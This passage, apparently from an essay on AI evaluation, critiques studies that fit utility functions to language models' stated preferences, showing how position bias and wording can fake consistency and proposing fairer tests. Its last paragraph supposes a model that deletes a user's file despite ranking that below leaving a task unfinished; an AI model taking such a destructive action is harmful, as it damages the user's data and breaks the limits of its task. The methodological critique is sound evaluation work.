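All the scores are well above zero, and GPT's are slightly higher than people's. Their size is harder to interpret. Simulated random choosers failed the test 99.9% of the time, so the area was about 0.001. If the scores were pass rates minus area, only about 28% of GPT's records would have passed, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that GPT was highly rational. The researchers may instead have subtracted scores on a graded measure of consistency, as Dean suggests. In either case, the scores show that some stable utility fits the choices better than chance, but they don't identify that utility or predict what GPT would choose next.

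*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, goes further by testing whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function. The researchers report that the fit improves as models become more capable, and they take this as evidence that the models have value systems of their own and don't merely repeat opinions. They also examine whether the models value gambles at their expected utility.

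Consistency is a weaker result than it may appear, because a habit unrelated to the outcomes can produce it. For example, a model might always pick whichever option comes first in the question. If the researcher always lists the outcomes in alphabetical order, the model will pick A over B, B over C and A over C. These choices contain no cycles, and a utility function fits them perfectly. That function would also predict the model's answers to new pairs, as long as the order stayed alphabetical.

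Asking each question in both orders exposes a model's habit of picking the first option, but doesn't by itself improve prediction. The model picks each outcome half the time, so a researcher who averages over the two orders would conclude that it is indifferent between all of them. The fitted utilities would then predict each answer no better than a coin toss, while the rule "it picks the first option" would predict every answer correctly. A fair test therefore compares the utilities with simple rules about the form of the question, as Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices, and scores both on questions the researcher didn't use for fitting.

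Wording causes a similar problem, as Davidson found with gambles. A language model receives every outcome as a description, so a researcher would have to reword the questions and check whether the same utilities still predict the answers. If they don't, the utilities may belong to the descriptions rather than the outcomes.

The hardest test is whether stated preferences predict what a model does when it can act, for example by editing files or sending messages. Utilities for outcomes aren't enough to predict this. Suppose a model's stated preferences rank leaving a task unfinished above deleting a user's file. To predict whether it will run a certain command, an observer also needs to know whether stopping is among the actions it considers, what probability it assigns to the command deleting the file, and whether it chooses by expected utility. If the model then deletes the file, its stated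 preference may not predict its actions, or it may have assigned a very low probability to the command deleting the file.
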